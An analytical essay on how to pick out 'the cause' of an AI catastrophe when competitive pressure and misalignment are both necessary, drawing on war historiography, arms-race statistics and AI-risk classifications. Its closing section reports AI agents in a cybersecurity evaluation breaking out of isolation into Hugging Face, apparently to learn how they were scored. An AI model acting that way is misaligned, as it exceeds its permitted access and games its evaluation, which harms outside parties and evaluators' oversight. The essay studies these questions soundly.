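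A more promising argument for taking people's choices of cause seriously is that those choices are useful. Many psychologists think that people pick out causes that would produce the same outcome in a wide range of circumstances, because such causes help them predict and intervene. The invented figures give this some support. With pressure at 0.9 and misalignment at 0.3, the risk of catastrophe is 27%. Lowering the chance of misalignment by ten percentage points reduces the risk to 18%, while the same reduction in pressure lowers it only to 24%. Misalignment, the factor more strongly correlated with catastrophe, is therefore also the one where a small reduction does more good, as long as the two reductions take the same effort.

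The score stops being useful when a factor is nearly always present. Competitive pressure then scores close to 0, as it would in an analysis of variance, even though every catastrophe in the basic case still requires it. If the public stopped picturing AI development without a race, people would always name the misaligned system as the cause.

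## Underlying and immediate causes in the study of war

Historians choose causes too, but they have more time than the people in psychologists' experiments, and their colleagues will criticize their choices. Many of the events they study resemble the basic case. A war often follows both a long rivalry and a particular incident, and it may seem that neither would have led to war alone.

### The truest explanation and the stated grievances

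Athens and Sparta went to war in 431 BC, less than halfway through a thirty-year truce. Each side had public grievances, such as Athens' support for Corcyra against Corinth, an ally of Sparta. Thucydides sets out these grievances in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, but says that the "truest explanation", and the one people had mentioned least, was "the growth of the Athenians to greatness, which brought fear to the Lacedaemonians" (the Spartans).

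Thucydides is contrasting a real motive with the reasons people gave in public. Readers often take this as a distinction between an underlying cause and an immediate one, and it is partly that, but an underlying cause need not be secret. Competitive pressure is the underlying cause whether a laboratory hides its fear of a rival behind talk of what customers need or says openly that it is racing, as some companies do in their safety policies.

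In C. F. Smith's 1919 translation, fear "forced" the Spartans to war, while in others it made war inevitable. The first wording partly excuses the Spartans, because it implies they had little choice. The second implies that some other quarrel would have started the war even without the dispute over Corcyra. People who say that the AI race "made" a catastrophe happen may mean either claim, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

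### The dispute over 1914

On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later. Russia mobilised in support of Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and France, and Britain entered the war on 4 August.

Historians who stress the underlying rivalry point to the alliances, with Germany and Austria-Hungary on one side and France and Russia on the other, and to the growth of their armed forces. The alliances help explain how a quarrel in the Balkans became a European war. But neither the alliances nor the naval race between Britain and Germany can explain by itself why the war began in 1914. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879 and had come through several crises without a general war, and the naval race had largely ended by 1912.

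In the early 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer blamed Germany alone for the First World War, which started a fierce controversy there. If German leaders deliberately sought war, as he argued, the assassination gave them an opportunity, and they could probably have found another. The AI counterpart would be a laboratory that had always intended to dominate the industry and cited its rivals only as an excuse for rushing.

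In *War by Time-Table* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor blamed the First World War on the railways. Each army planned to mobilise by train on a detailed timetable, and its generals thought improvising would cause chaos. A country that mobilised late risked meeting an enemy who was ready, so when one power began, the others felt they had to follow. Germany's plan sent its troops through Belgium to attack France at once, which left no gap between mobilising and fighting. In Taylor's account, the governments wanted to threaten war, but their mobilisation plans led them into fighting one.

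Taylor had earlier compared wars with road accidents in his book on the Second World War, as summarised in Military History Matters' *The Origins of the Second World War*. Every road accident is ultimately due to the invention of the internal combustion engine and people's wish to travel, but a driver charged with dangerous driving would be unwise to offer the existence of cars as his only defence. Similarly, the Second World War was partly due to the "international anarchy" of a world divided between great powers. That anarchy existed in peaceful years too, so it can explain why wars happen at all, but not why Germany invaded Poland in September 1939.

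A laboratory that blames the race for a catastrophe is like the driver, though its excuse may be somewhat better. If its directors would have waited six months had there been no rival, the competition was more like a passenger shouting at the driver to hurry. A court would consider the passenger's role but would probably still convict the driver.

Christopher Clark argues in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) that no single country was to blame for the First World War and that each stumbled into it without realising. He begins in 1903, with the murder of the king of Serbia. His account resembles Critch's first explanation of his own story, in which no agent is primarily responsible.

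The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow gives the assassination much more weight. Lebow (2009) argues that historians have to test causal claims with counterfactuals because nobody can rerun history. A Washington Times (2014) review of his later book, *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, lists some ways the day could have gone differently. Princip's pistol might have jammed, the archduke might have left Sarajevo after conspirators threw a bomb at him earlier that day, or his driver, who took a wrong turn and stopped to back up, might have driven on. Lebow describes two alternative histories, and in the better one there is no world war.

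These details show how easily the archduke could have survived, but peace might not have lasted even if he had. In a collection edited by Goertz and Levy (2005), Lebow writes about the war's contingency, William Thompson about "powderkegs" and "sparks", and Paul Schroeder about an "unavoidable war". Whether avoiding one crisis would have prevented a general war depends on how often such crises would have occurred and how long the underlying tension would have lasted. If, for illustration, each year after 1914 had a 15% chance of a crisis that would start a general war, the chance of war over another ten years of tension would have been 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If the tension had eased after three years, the chance would have been about 39%. So Lebow's case also depends on what Europe would have been like in 1917 or 1920, which is much harder to judge than whether a driver might have missed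 a turning.

### Carr's rule: choose causes that teach something

In *What is History?*, the British historian E. H. Carr illustrates his rule with a car accident. Jones, who has drunk too much at a party, drives home in a car with bad brakes and kills Robinson at a blind corner. Robinson was crossing the road to buy cigarettes. He would have lived if he hadn't been a smoker, but Carr imagines sending away anyone who insists on this at the inquiry.

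Carr accepts that the cigarettes made a difference. He calls them an "accidental" cause because we can learn nothing from them about other accidents. He calls drink, brakes and blind corners "rational" causes because they apply to other cases and we could reduce road deaths by addressing them. Carr thinks historians should select rational causes.

Pressure and misalignment both qualify as causes under Carr's rule. Competition can encourage haste in many industries, the training methods that gave one system a dangerous goal may do the same to the next, and governments and companies could try to reduce either. The rule is better at removing trivial factors, but the result depends on how generally we describe a cause. If the laboratory's best tester had flu in the week of the release and would otherwise have found the fault, Carr would leave out the flu, because "flu causes AI catastrophes"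 is a useless generalisation. But the same events also support a useful one, that laboratories that rely on one tester miss dangerous faults.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis makes a related criticism in *The Landscape of History*. He argues that Robinson's craving for nicotine is a perfectly rational explanation of why Robinson crossed the road, so Carr's two categories blur even in Carr's own example. Gaddis also asks who decides whether historians have drawn the right lessons, since Carr often drew the wrong ones. Richard Evans, in the Institute of Historical Research's *The Two Faces of E.H. Carr*, rejects the idea that historians should care about causes only so far as they help with future policy. It seems odd for a cause to become less important to a past event because nobody can use the knowledge any more. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would still have had causes, even though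 nobody would be left to learn from them.

Carr also quotes Montesquieu, who wrote that if a single battle ruined a state, there must have been a general cause that let one battle ruin it. In an AI catastrophe, the general cause would be whatever let one release do so much damage. Companies and governments may have already connected such systems to power grids and weapons, which is a different factor from both the race and the system's goals.

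Carr disagrees with writers who go further than Montesquieu and treat accidents as unimportant because they cancel out in the long run. He sees no reason to believe that another accident made up for Lenin's early death. Similarly, a laboratory's lucky decision to hold back one system might permanently change what happens, even if the race continued.

### Bloch's rule: choose the least lasting condition

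In *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, the French historian Marc Bloch notes that historians normally leave out the most general causes. No military historian lists gravity among the reasons for a victory, because it acts on both sides' shells. Bloch calls more particular but long-lasting factors conditions, and the most particular factor the cause. In John Law's time in eighteenth-century France, for example, inflation raised prices everywhere because banknotes could circulate through a well-connected economy. That economy existed before the inflation and outlasted it, so it was only a condition of the rise in prices, while the inflation was the cause.

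The AI race resembles the French economy. It began before this system existed and might well continue after a catastrophe if some companies survived. The system's goals are unique to it, so Bloch's rule seems to select misalignment as the cause.

But that compares a whole race with the faults of one system. The technical difficulty of alignment is at least as lasting as the race, and a rival's surprise launch is as specific as any system's goals. If a laboratory had kept a misaligned system unreleased for a year and then deployed it within days of the rival's launch, the cause under Bloch's rule would be that launch, which is a form of competitive pressure. The result depends on whether we describe each factor as a lasting condition or a recent event.

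Bloch also gives the example of a man who falls to his death from a mountain path. He could not have fallen without gravity, the mountain or the path, but people say a misstep killed him. Gaddis quotes Bloch's three reasons: the misstep came last, it was the most exceptional factor, and it was the one "which could have been most easily avoided".

If we select the cause by how easily someone could have avoided the outcome, we will usually choose the deployment over both pressure and misalignment, because the directors could have waited. But as with the choice of contrast, the answer depends on whose options we consider, so a historian who uses this test must first decide who should have acted.

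Bloch's and Carr's rules can also conflict. The driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo does well on Bloch's three tests because it was recent compared with the alliances, unusual, and easy to avoid. It does as badly on Carr's rule as Robinson's cigarettes do, because giving drivers better directions would not prevent wars in general.

Bloch thought his distinction useful for research but warned against taking it too seriously, because he saw setting one cause above mere "conditions" as quite arbitrary. He quoted the economist François Simiand's example of an epidemic. A doctor treats the spread of a microbe as the cause and the dirt and ill health that come with poverty as conditions, while a sociologist treats the poverty as the cause and the biology as a condition. Bloch thought the "superstition" of the single cause was too often a disguised search for someone to hold responsible, which is a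 judge's task. A scholar asks why something happened and accepts that the answer may not be simple.

### How far back to go

Historians also need to decide where to stop tracing causes. Gaddis proposes a principle of diminishing relevance, by which we presume that a cause is less relevant the longer it precedes its consequence. A history of the attack on Pearl Harbor might go back from the Japanese aircraft carriers to the American oil embargo, the occupation of French Indochina and the Great Depression. It wouldn't normally go back to the volcanic origin of Japan, even though the attack couldn't have happened without it.

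This gives the later factor an advantage, but competitive pressure is not a distant cause just because it began long ago. It may have been as strong at the time of the release as it was five years earlier, much as gravity was still acting when Bloch's climber slipped. Diminishing relevance applies better to events, such as the founding of the first AI company, than to conditions that persist.

Gaddis also discusses Clayton Roberts's idea of a "point of no return", the moment at which an earlier balance ended. For the English Civil War, Roberts places it in 1637, when a new service book was imposed on the Scottish Church. For an AI catastrophe, it might come before the deployment, perhaps when customers began to depend on a system that the laboratory had not finished testing. In Christiano's and Critch's stories, people lose the ability to stop the machines so gradually that there may be no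 such moment.

### What the statistics on arms races show

Political scientists have tried to measure whether arms races make war more likely. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) compared 99 disputes between states. He multiplied the rates at which the two sides had been increasing their military power before each dispute, so the result was high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

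A product can be misleading, though, because two countries whose forces each grow by 9.5% a year get almost the same score as a pair growing by 30% and 3%, who are hardly racing. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both Wallace's index and his coding of the cases, and tried to replicate the result using disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested several measures of an arms race on several sets of disputes. Miller (2025) reviews the figures. Sample's row in this table is from one of her tests, which applied Diehl's measure to disputes between major states.

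| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's figures still show more wars after arms races, but they include only 13 arms races, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If arms races had no effect on war, a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time. Sample found a positive and statistically significant relationship whichever measure or set of disputes she used. Miller accepts that arms races and escalation go together, but thinks Wallace's original conclusions were "far too stark".

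Part of the argument was about the two world wars. These studies count pairs of countries, so one large war can appear as many cases that are not independent evidence. Sample found that removing the disputed pairs did not change her results much.

Arms races and wars might still be correlated even if arms races caused no wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if the new weapons made leaders more willing to fight in a crisis. It would be indirect if arming led to war through something else, such as the rise of more aggressive politicians. It would be spurious if hostility between two countries caused them to arm and also to fight, but the arming itself did not make war more likely.

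A hypothetical example shows how strong a spurious link could be. Suppose that bitter enemies go to war in 40% of their disputes and other countries in 5%, whether or not they have been arming. Suppose that bitter enemies account for 60% of the disputes that follow arms races, but only 10% of the rest. War would then follow 26% of disputes with an arms race and 8.5% of those without one. These rates are almost exactly the same as Sample's, although the weapons have no effect in this example.

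### Why the figures don't explain one war

Even if the link is causal, it can't establish what caused the war of 1914. In Sample's figures, 39 of the 53 disputes with an arms race didn't lead to war, and 17 of the 31 wars had no arms race before them. Pearl's formula for the probability of necessity, applied to her rates, gives a 68% chance that a war after an arms race would not have happened without the arms race. Diehl's rates give 47% and Wallace's 95%. All three percentages rest on the assumption of no confounding, which Crescenzi and Diehl questioned.

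The 68% is also an average over very different wars, so it can't by itself settle what caused any one of them. A historian of 1914 can use evidence such as who ordered which army to mobilise, and what the German chancellor wrote to Vienna, to argue that the arms race mattered more or less than usual.

These studies could not have shown how much triggers matter anyway, because every case in them begins with a dispute, a trigger like the Sarajevo assassination. They compare disputes with an arms race to disputes without one. A study that instead followed pairs of heavily armed rivals and compared years with a serious crisis to years without one would probably make crises look like the main cause of war. A study of misaligned systems alone would likewise favour competitive pressure as the cause, because misalignment would be present in every case.

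### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The rivalry is easier to separate from the trigger in 1914 than in AI, because the 1914 trigger came from outside the arms race. Princip didn't belong to any of the great powers' armies, and his plot would have existed without it. Misalignment is a fault in the systems that AI companies are racing to build. If nobody had been racing, the misaligned system might not have existed, or might have had different goals, as in the haste case.

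Part of the danger in 1914 was that weapons would work as intended, as when German guns fired at the people German officers aimed them at. A misaligned AI system can harm the country that built it, so a country gains nothing by winning a race to build one. Better engineering of an AI system's goals could remove the danger that both sides fear, while it would have made the weapons of 1914 more dangerous.

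The triggers are also replaceable for different reasons. Another Balkan crisis might have replaced the assassination because the region had many unrelated quarrels. Another laboratory's misaligned system could replace the first because both laboratories use similar methods and make similar mistakes. If researchers discovered how to correct the fault, they might remove the trigger and its replacements together, whereas no diplomat could have settled all the Balkan quarrels at once.

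Governments in 1914 also had more time to respond than people might have with a catastrophic AI system. Britain entered the war 37 days after the assassination, and several governments could have chosen differently in that time. If an AI system left no time to respond, the decisions that mattered would all come before the trigger.

The railway timetables Taylor describes are a closer parallel to misalignment than the assassination is. Rival armies produced them while preparing for war, and if Taylor was right, they led to an outcome most of the governments had not wanted. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe also use the railways as an example when writing about AI risk. The parallel is imperfect because a minister in 1914 could have asked to see the timetables, while developers can't reliably read a system's goals from the numbers that training produced.

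## How classifications of AI risk choose a cause

Unlike historians, people who classify AI risks select a cause before the event. They do this by deciding which heading a kind of catastrophe belongs under, usually "misalignment", "misuse" (people deliberately using AI to do harm) or "structural risk" (harm that comes from the incentives many parties face). The rule for choosing a heading is unstated in most classifications, but anyone who later divides a research budget between the headings relies on it.

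### The last step in the chain

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both perspectives tend to cover only the last step in a causal chain, either a system behaving in an unintended way or a person misusing it. Policymakers then choose remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for the culprit.

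In the basic case, a last-step rule selects misalignment, because the system's behaviour comes after deployment and just before the harm. If only human steps count, the rule selects the directors' decision to deploy. Either way, competitive pressure comes too early in the chain for the rule to select it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared it would be oversensitive and make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that more and better engineers might have helped, but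 that the pressures on them also had to change.

They then propose their own test, which is to consider what would happen if one person or organisation behaved differently. In the accident perspective, this could mean a more careful engineer. In the misuse perspective, it could mean a villain with different motives or no access to the technology. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

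The basic case isn't structural by this test. Although the race was necessary for the catastrophe, there would have been none if the directors had held the system back. The second-laboratory case is structural, because the rival would have deployed instead. The test therefore detects whether another actor would have taken the first one's place, much as in Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, and not whether there was competitive pressure.

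The Uber crash doesn't easily pass the test either, since a single engineer who left emergency braking enabled might have saved the pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count the crash as partly structural because incentives made the dangerous choice more likely. "Structural" can thus mean that somebody else would have made the same choice or that the person who made it was under pressure, and a catastrophe can have either feature without the other.

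### Places to intervene, drivers and responsibility

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four "risk sources that warrant intervention": malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It describes their causes as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, respectively.

The basic case fits two of the headings. It belongs under the AI race because competition drove a laboratory to deploy an unsafe system, and under rogue AIs because the system pursued goals its developers would reject. The haste case also fits a third, organizational risks, which include failing to invest in safety research. Hendrycks and his co-authors list places where someone could intervene, which is closer to listing contributing causes than to selecting one. That suits an overview, but anyone who counts disasters by heading will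 count the basic case twice and the haste case three times, unless they add a rule for choosing one heading.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) gives a key driver for each of four areas of risk. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes happen because the real world is complicated, and structural risks come from the interaction of many agents, none of which is at fault alone. The paper divides the risks by the remedies they need, since stopping a hostile user takes different methods from stopping a hostile system.

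Google DeepMind counts a system as misaligned only if it knowingly acts against its developers' intentions, so applying this rule depends on what the system knew, which the basic case leaves out. If Christiano's automated financial adviser buys into a Ponzi scheme, the purchase is misalignment if the adviser realises that its owner would object and a mistake if it doesn't. Under this rule, the race will also seldom count as the cause, because one knowingly disobedient system is enough for an agent to be at fault.

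*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies risks by who or what "bears primary responsibility": humans who use AI as a tool (misuse), AI systems themselves (misalignment), or effects that emerge from complex systems (systemic risks). It treats race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" rather than a separate category, because racing makes all three kinds of risk more likely and more severe. It also counts accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate as amplifiers.

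Such a classification therefore makes misalignment the cause in the basic case before anyone looks at the facts, because it doesn't count the race as a possible cause. Calling the race an amplifier also suggests that there was already a risk to amplify, but in the basic case the risk without pressure is zero. With less extreme numbers, either factor can be called an amplifier of the risk. In the invented table used earlier to measure shares, misalignment multiplies the risk by more than pressure does, so it is the bigger amplifier.

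Here are the verdicts of all five rules on the three cases:

| Rule | Basic case | Second-laboratory case | Haste case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last causal step | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Would changing one agent's behaviour lower the risk? (Zwetsloot and Dafoe) | Yes, so not structural | No, so structural | Yes, so not structural |
| Where could someone intervene? (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Race and rogue AI | Race and rogue AI | Race, rogue AI and organization |
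| Which party, if any, is the adversary? (Google DeepMind) | Misalignment, if the system knows | The same | The same |
| Who bears primary responsibility? (Grey and Segerie) | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment |

Three of the five classifications put the catastrophe under "misalignment" in every column, whether or not a rival was waiting to deploy and whether or not the race produced the misalignment. A reader who knows only that someone classified a catastrophe as misalignment has learned almost nothing about what would have prevented it.

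Grey and Segerie know the boundaries are rough. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit neatly into one category, and say they chose their headings to help explain the risks.

Other authors define the headings so that they exclude each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, contrast a catastrophe in which a misaligned system takes over with one in which people use an aligned system to dominate everyone else. The second kind requires a fairly well-aligned system, because people can't carry out their plans with a system that doesn't follow their instructions. The heading depends on whose goals the system served. In the basic case the system served its own goals, so the heading is misalignment, regardless of why the laboratory hurried.

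### Whether "accident" is an excuse

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues that dividing AI risk into accident and misuse is harmful. He objects that "accident" suggests an effect nobody could have predicted, when the risk was painfully obvious and people didn't take it seriously enough. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain, but he thinks hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, and that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of extinction for a large personal benefit. He expects most of the risk to be structural, as with climate change.

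Several people who replied to Krueger understood the words differently. Shah said that when a company releases a product, "accident" makes him think of blame. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. "Structural", by contrast, sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, though he still thought "structural" was often the better description.

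Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended the distinction itself. He said newcomers often assume that if AI kills everyone, somebody must have wanted it to, and that they keep assuming this after many corrections. He needed a way to say that the people who switched the system on did not want that outcome. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident.

In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger gives the most explicit selection rule in any of these sources. If someone tries to become a dictator with an AI system but fails to align it, he classifies the result as an accident, because what the person wanted doesn't matter if they can't make the system do it. This rule classifies the mixed case by what determined the outcome, and it would make the basic case an accident too. But it is a poor guide to blame, since it groups the would-be dictator with a careful engineer who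 was unlucky.

Krueger uses "structural" in a sense that owes a lot to Clarke and Whittlestone. Their *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure mainly as a perspective one can take on any risk, rather than a category of risks. So it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how important incentives are in producing a given risk, or how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures.

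They also found it useful to talk about risks that arise mostly from structural causes, and their examples include Christiano's alignment-failure story. Clarke later doubted that this was useful. In a reply to a critic, he wrote that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. We could say "misuse" when the cause is mostly intentions, "accident" when it is mostly incompetence and "structural" when it is mostly incentives, but he found it unclear what "mostly" means and thought the labels added little. The basic case supports his view, because when two conditions are both necessary for an outcome, we can't say how much of it each one caused.

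### Bargaining or alignment in the production web

Critch and Christiano argued at length about which failure destroys humanity in the "production web", Critch's story of the automated companies. Christiano thought the companies were clearly misaligned. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds for its shareholders, who need food and oxygen. He asked why its automated chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading.

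Critch replied that by then the boards would have cut back their checks on the machines to keep pace with rivals, perhaps against the machines' advice. He called the boards' failure to agree to slow down a bargaining failure, and said each machine was highly aligned in the sense that it followed its board's instruction to go faster.

Christiano answered that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting away from what they really want. The dispute is therefore partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating nearly aligned systems as fully aligned, since a system that gets each decision right with probability 0.9999 will almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a million decisions. Christiano is willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but thinks the systems in the story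 are far from aligned by any measure.

Their two diagnoses are compatible because, as Shah noted in his review, the story requires both failures. They disagree about how much of a disadvantage a company faces if it keeps caring about people while its competitors don't.

Christiano thinks that spending on human needs puts a person at very little competitive disadvantage. Suppose that people save 99% of their income on average, and one person saves 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his argument. Competition this weak couldn't force anyone to give up the farmland.

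Critch thinks the pressure starts earlier and has a different source. He imagines two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficient production emerges in one culture and makes it more productive, and the other culture copies it to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders, but together the steps amount to a large change. Christiano asks why people who seek power for its own sake would beat people who invest just as much in order to protect human life. He also doubts that production-minded companies in rival countries would cooperate, since a company that gives away its methods loses to one that sells them.

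Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, thought governments would step in, because the great powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction, and honest AI advisers would warn them. He agreed that competition is the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, but he expected reasonably good alignment to remove most of the risk. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between cultures will end in human extinction this century.

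Both sides could accept every step in the story and still make different predictions about a world in which alignment research succeeds. Critch expects competition to erode the alignment or do harm despite it, while Christiano and Shulman expect aligned systems to help people avoid both outcomes. Relevant evidence includes whether companies cut back human checks on AI systems that work well, and how much business they lose if they keep them. One participant suggested that the whole dispute might depend on how much work those checks take. If a small team can do a check in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned to begin with, but if a check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description is better.

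Critch and Christiano also disagreed about where an additional researcher would do the most good. Critch favoured research on bargaining and cooperation, partly because companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what they want. Christiano thought alignment was the easiest place to make progress.

### The cause someone can use

Most of these classifications have a practical aim, which suggests a different defence of singling out one cause. Perhaps "the cause" is just the condition that somebody can do something about.

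The philosopher R. G. Collingwood described this sense of "cause" in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). He says people would laugh at someone who claimed to have found the cause of cancer but added that nobody could produce or prevent that cause, because in practical sciences such as medicine a cause is something we can control. Different people can therefore correctly name different causes of the same event, each naming the condition they can control. For an engineer who chooses the training method, the cause of the AI catastrophe is misalignment, while for a government that could have negotiated a slowdown, it is the race. For a citizen who can influence neither, the catastrophe has no cause in this sense.

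Collingwood's rule doesn't always select a single factor. A chief executive may be able to delay a release and move staff to alignment research, so both competitive pressure and misalignment are partly within her control.

A recent theory selects causes by the needs of the person asking rather than by control. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) measures an explanation by how much it improves the listener's decisions. In the paper's example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the dry weather. Alice is explaining the fire to Bob, who lives nearby and could replace his own thatched roof, so she should tell him about the thatch. If he were deciding whether to move to a wetter area, she should tell him about the drought instead.

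The fire has the same structure as the basic case, so the same calculation applies. Suppose a treaty negotiator knows that there was a race and that the system was misaligned, but not which of them caused the catastrophe. She considers four possibilities equally likely: only the race was a cause, only the misalignment was, both were necessary, or either was enough. Let a treaty to slow development be worth 0. Having no treaty is worth −1 if the race was a cause, because the danger continues, and 4 if it was not, because the world keeps the benefits of faster progress.

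| What she hears | Possibilities left | Expected value of no treaty | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | (4 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.25 | No treaty |
| "Misalignment caused it" | All except the race alone | (4 − 1 − 1) / 3 = 0.67 | No treaty |
| "The race caused it" | All except misalignment alone | −1 | Treaty |

In fact both factors were necessary, so having no treaty has a value of −1. Both explanations are true, and each rules out one possibility in four, but only the explanation about the race leads her to the better choice. For an official deciding whether to pay for alignment research, only the explanation about misalignment would do so.

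Which cause is useful to name also depends on what the listener already knows. An engineer who has spent a month studying the failed system gains nothing from hearing that it was misaligned. She might gain more from learning that a particular test was cut short to meet the launch date, because she could then insist on finishing that test next time.

A regulator may do better to cite the lack of required approval before release than competition or misalignment. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete fiercely yet rarely race to the bottom on safety, because they need approval before selling a drug and face heavy liability if it hurts people. AI developers mostly lack such constraints. A regulator could do much more about a missing approval requirement than about competition between companies.

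The best cause to name depends on the audience, not the speaker's profession. Harding and colleagues make this point about an old example in which a physician, a barrister, a carriage-builder and a town planner each give a different cause for the same fatal crash. If the physician saw the crash and a court asks her whether the driver was distracted, she shouldn't describe the victim's internal injuries. Likewise, an alignment engineer advising treaty negotiators should talk about the race if that is what the negotiators can change.

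Naming one cause can also mislead people about the other. Suppose Bob has forgotten Charlie's birthday and arrives late to meet him, then asks Alice why Charlie is cross. If she mentions only the lateness, Bob will reasonably infer that the birthday didn't matter, since she could have mentioned it. Similarly, if an official report gives misalignment as the cause and doesn't mention the race, readers may infer that the race didn't matter.

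Usefulness is a principled ground in that there is a right answer about what to cite once we fix the listener, the decision and the values at stake. But that answer can change without any change in the catastrophe. If the benefits of faster progress were worth 2 instead of 4, the negotiator would choose a treaty before hearing any explanation, so telling her about the race would no longer improve her choice. It would be strange to conclude that the race had become less of a cause.

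Harding and colleagues can accept this, because theirs is a theory of explanation. They assume that both factors are causes, and use the listener's decision only to choose which true statement to make. Their account doesn't answer "which of the two was the cause?", but it is a good answer to "which should I tell you about?", provided the speaker admits that this is the question. Their model also assumes a speaker who wants only to help the listener. A laboratory explaining its own disaster has other interests, and could choose an audience and a decision that make its rivals, or its engineers, the natural ones to mention.

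Some decisions are about the past, such as whether a jury should convict. The jurors need to know what the laboratory's directors knew and what else they could have done, even if the laboratory has closed and nobody can use the information to prevent anything.

### Causes of the Hugging Face break-in

The scope of an inquiry can affect which cause people name. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. This explains the break-in by the agents' aims, which suggests misalignment. But METR had set out to study the agents, so it was most likely to find an explanation of that kind.

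OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and, Axios reported, began rewriting its safety rules. In doing so, the company treated the incident as something it could prevent by supervising its systems better, as Collingwood would expect of the party in control. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world, so the failure of that isolation was also a necessary condition. Hendrycks et al. would probably classify that failure as an organizational risk.

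Critics outside OpenAI looked at the company's conduct. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. The investigation didn't presume a cause, but it concerned the company's choices rather than a machine's goals.

These accounts can all be correct, since the agents' aims, the weak isolation and the company's decisions could each have been necessary. Adding competitive pressure as a cause would require a different kind of evidence, such as records showing that OpenAI would have isolated the agents better or run the evaluation later without rivals.
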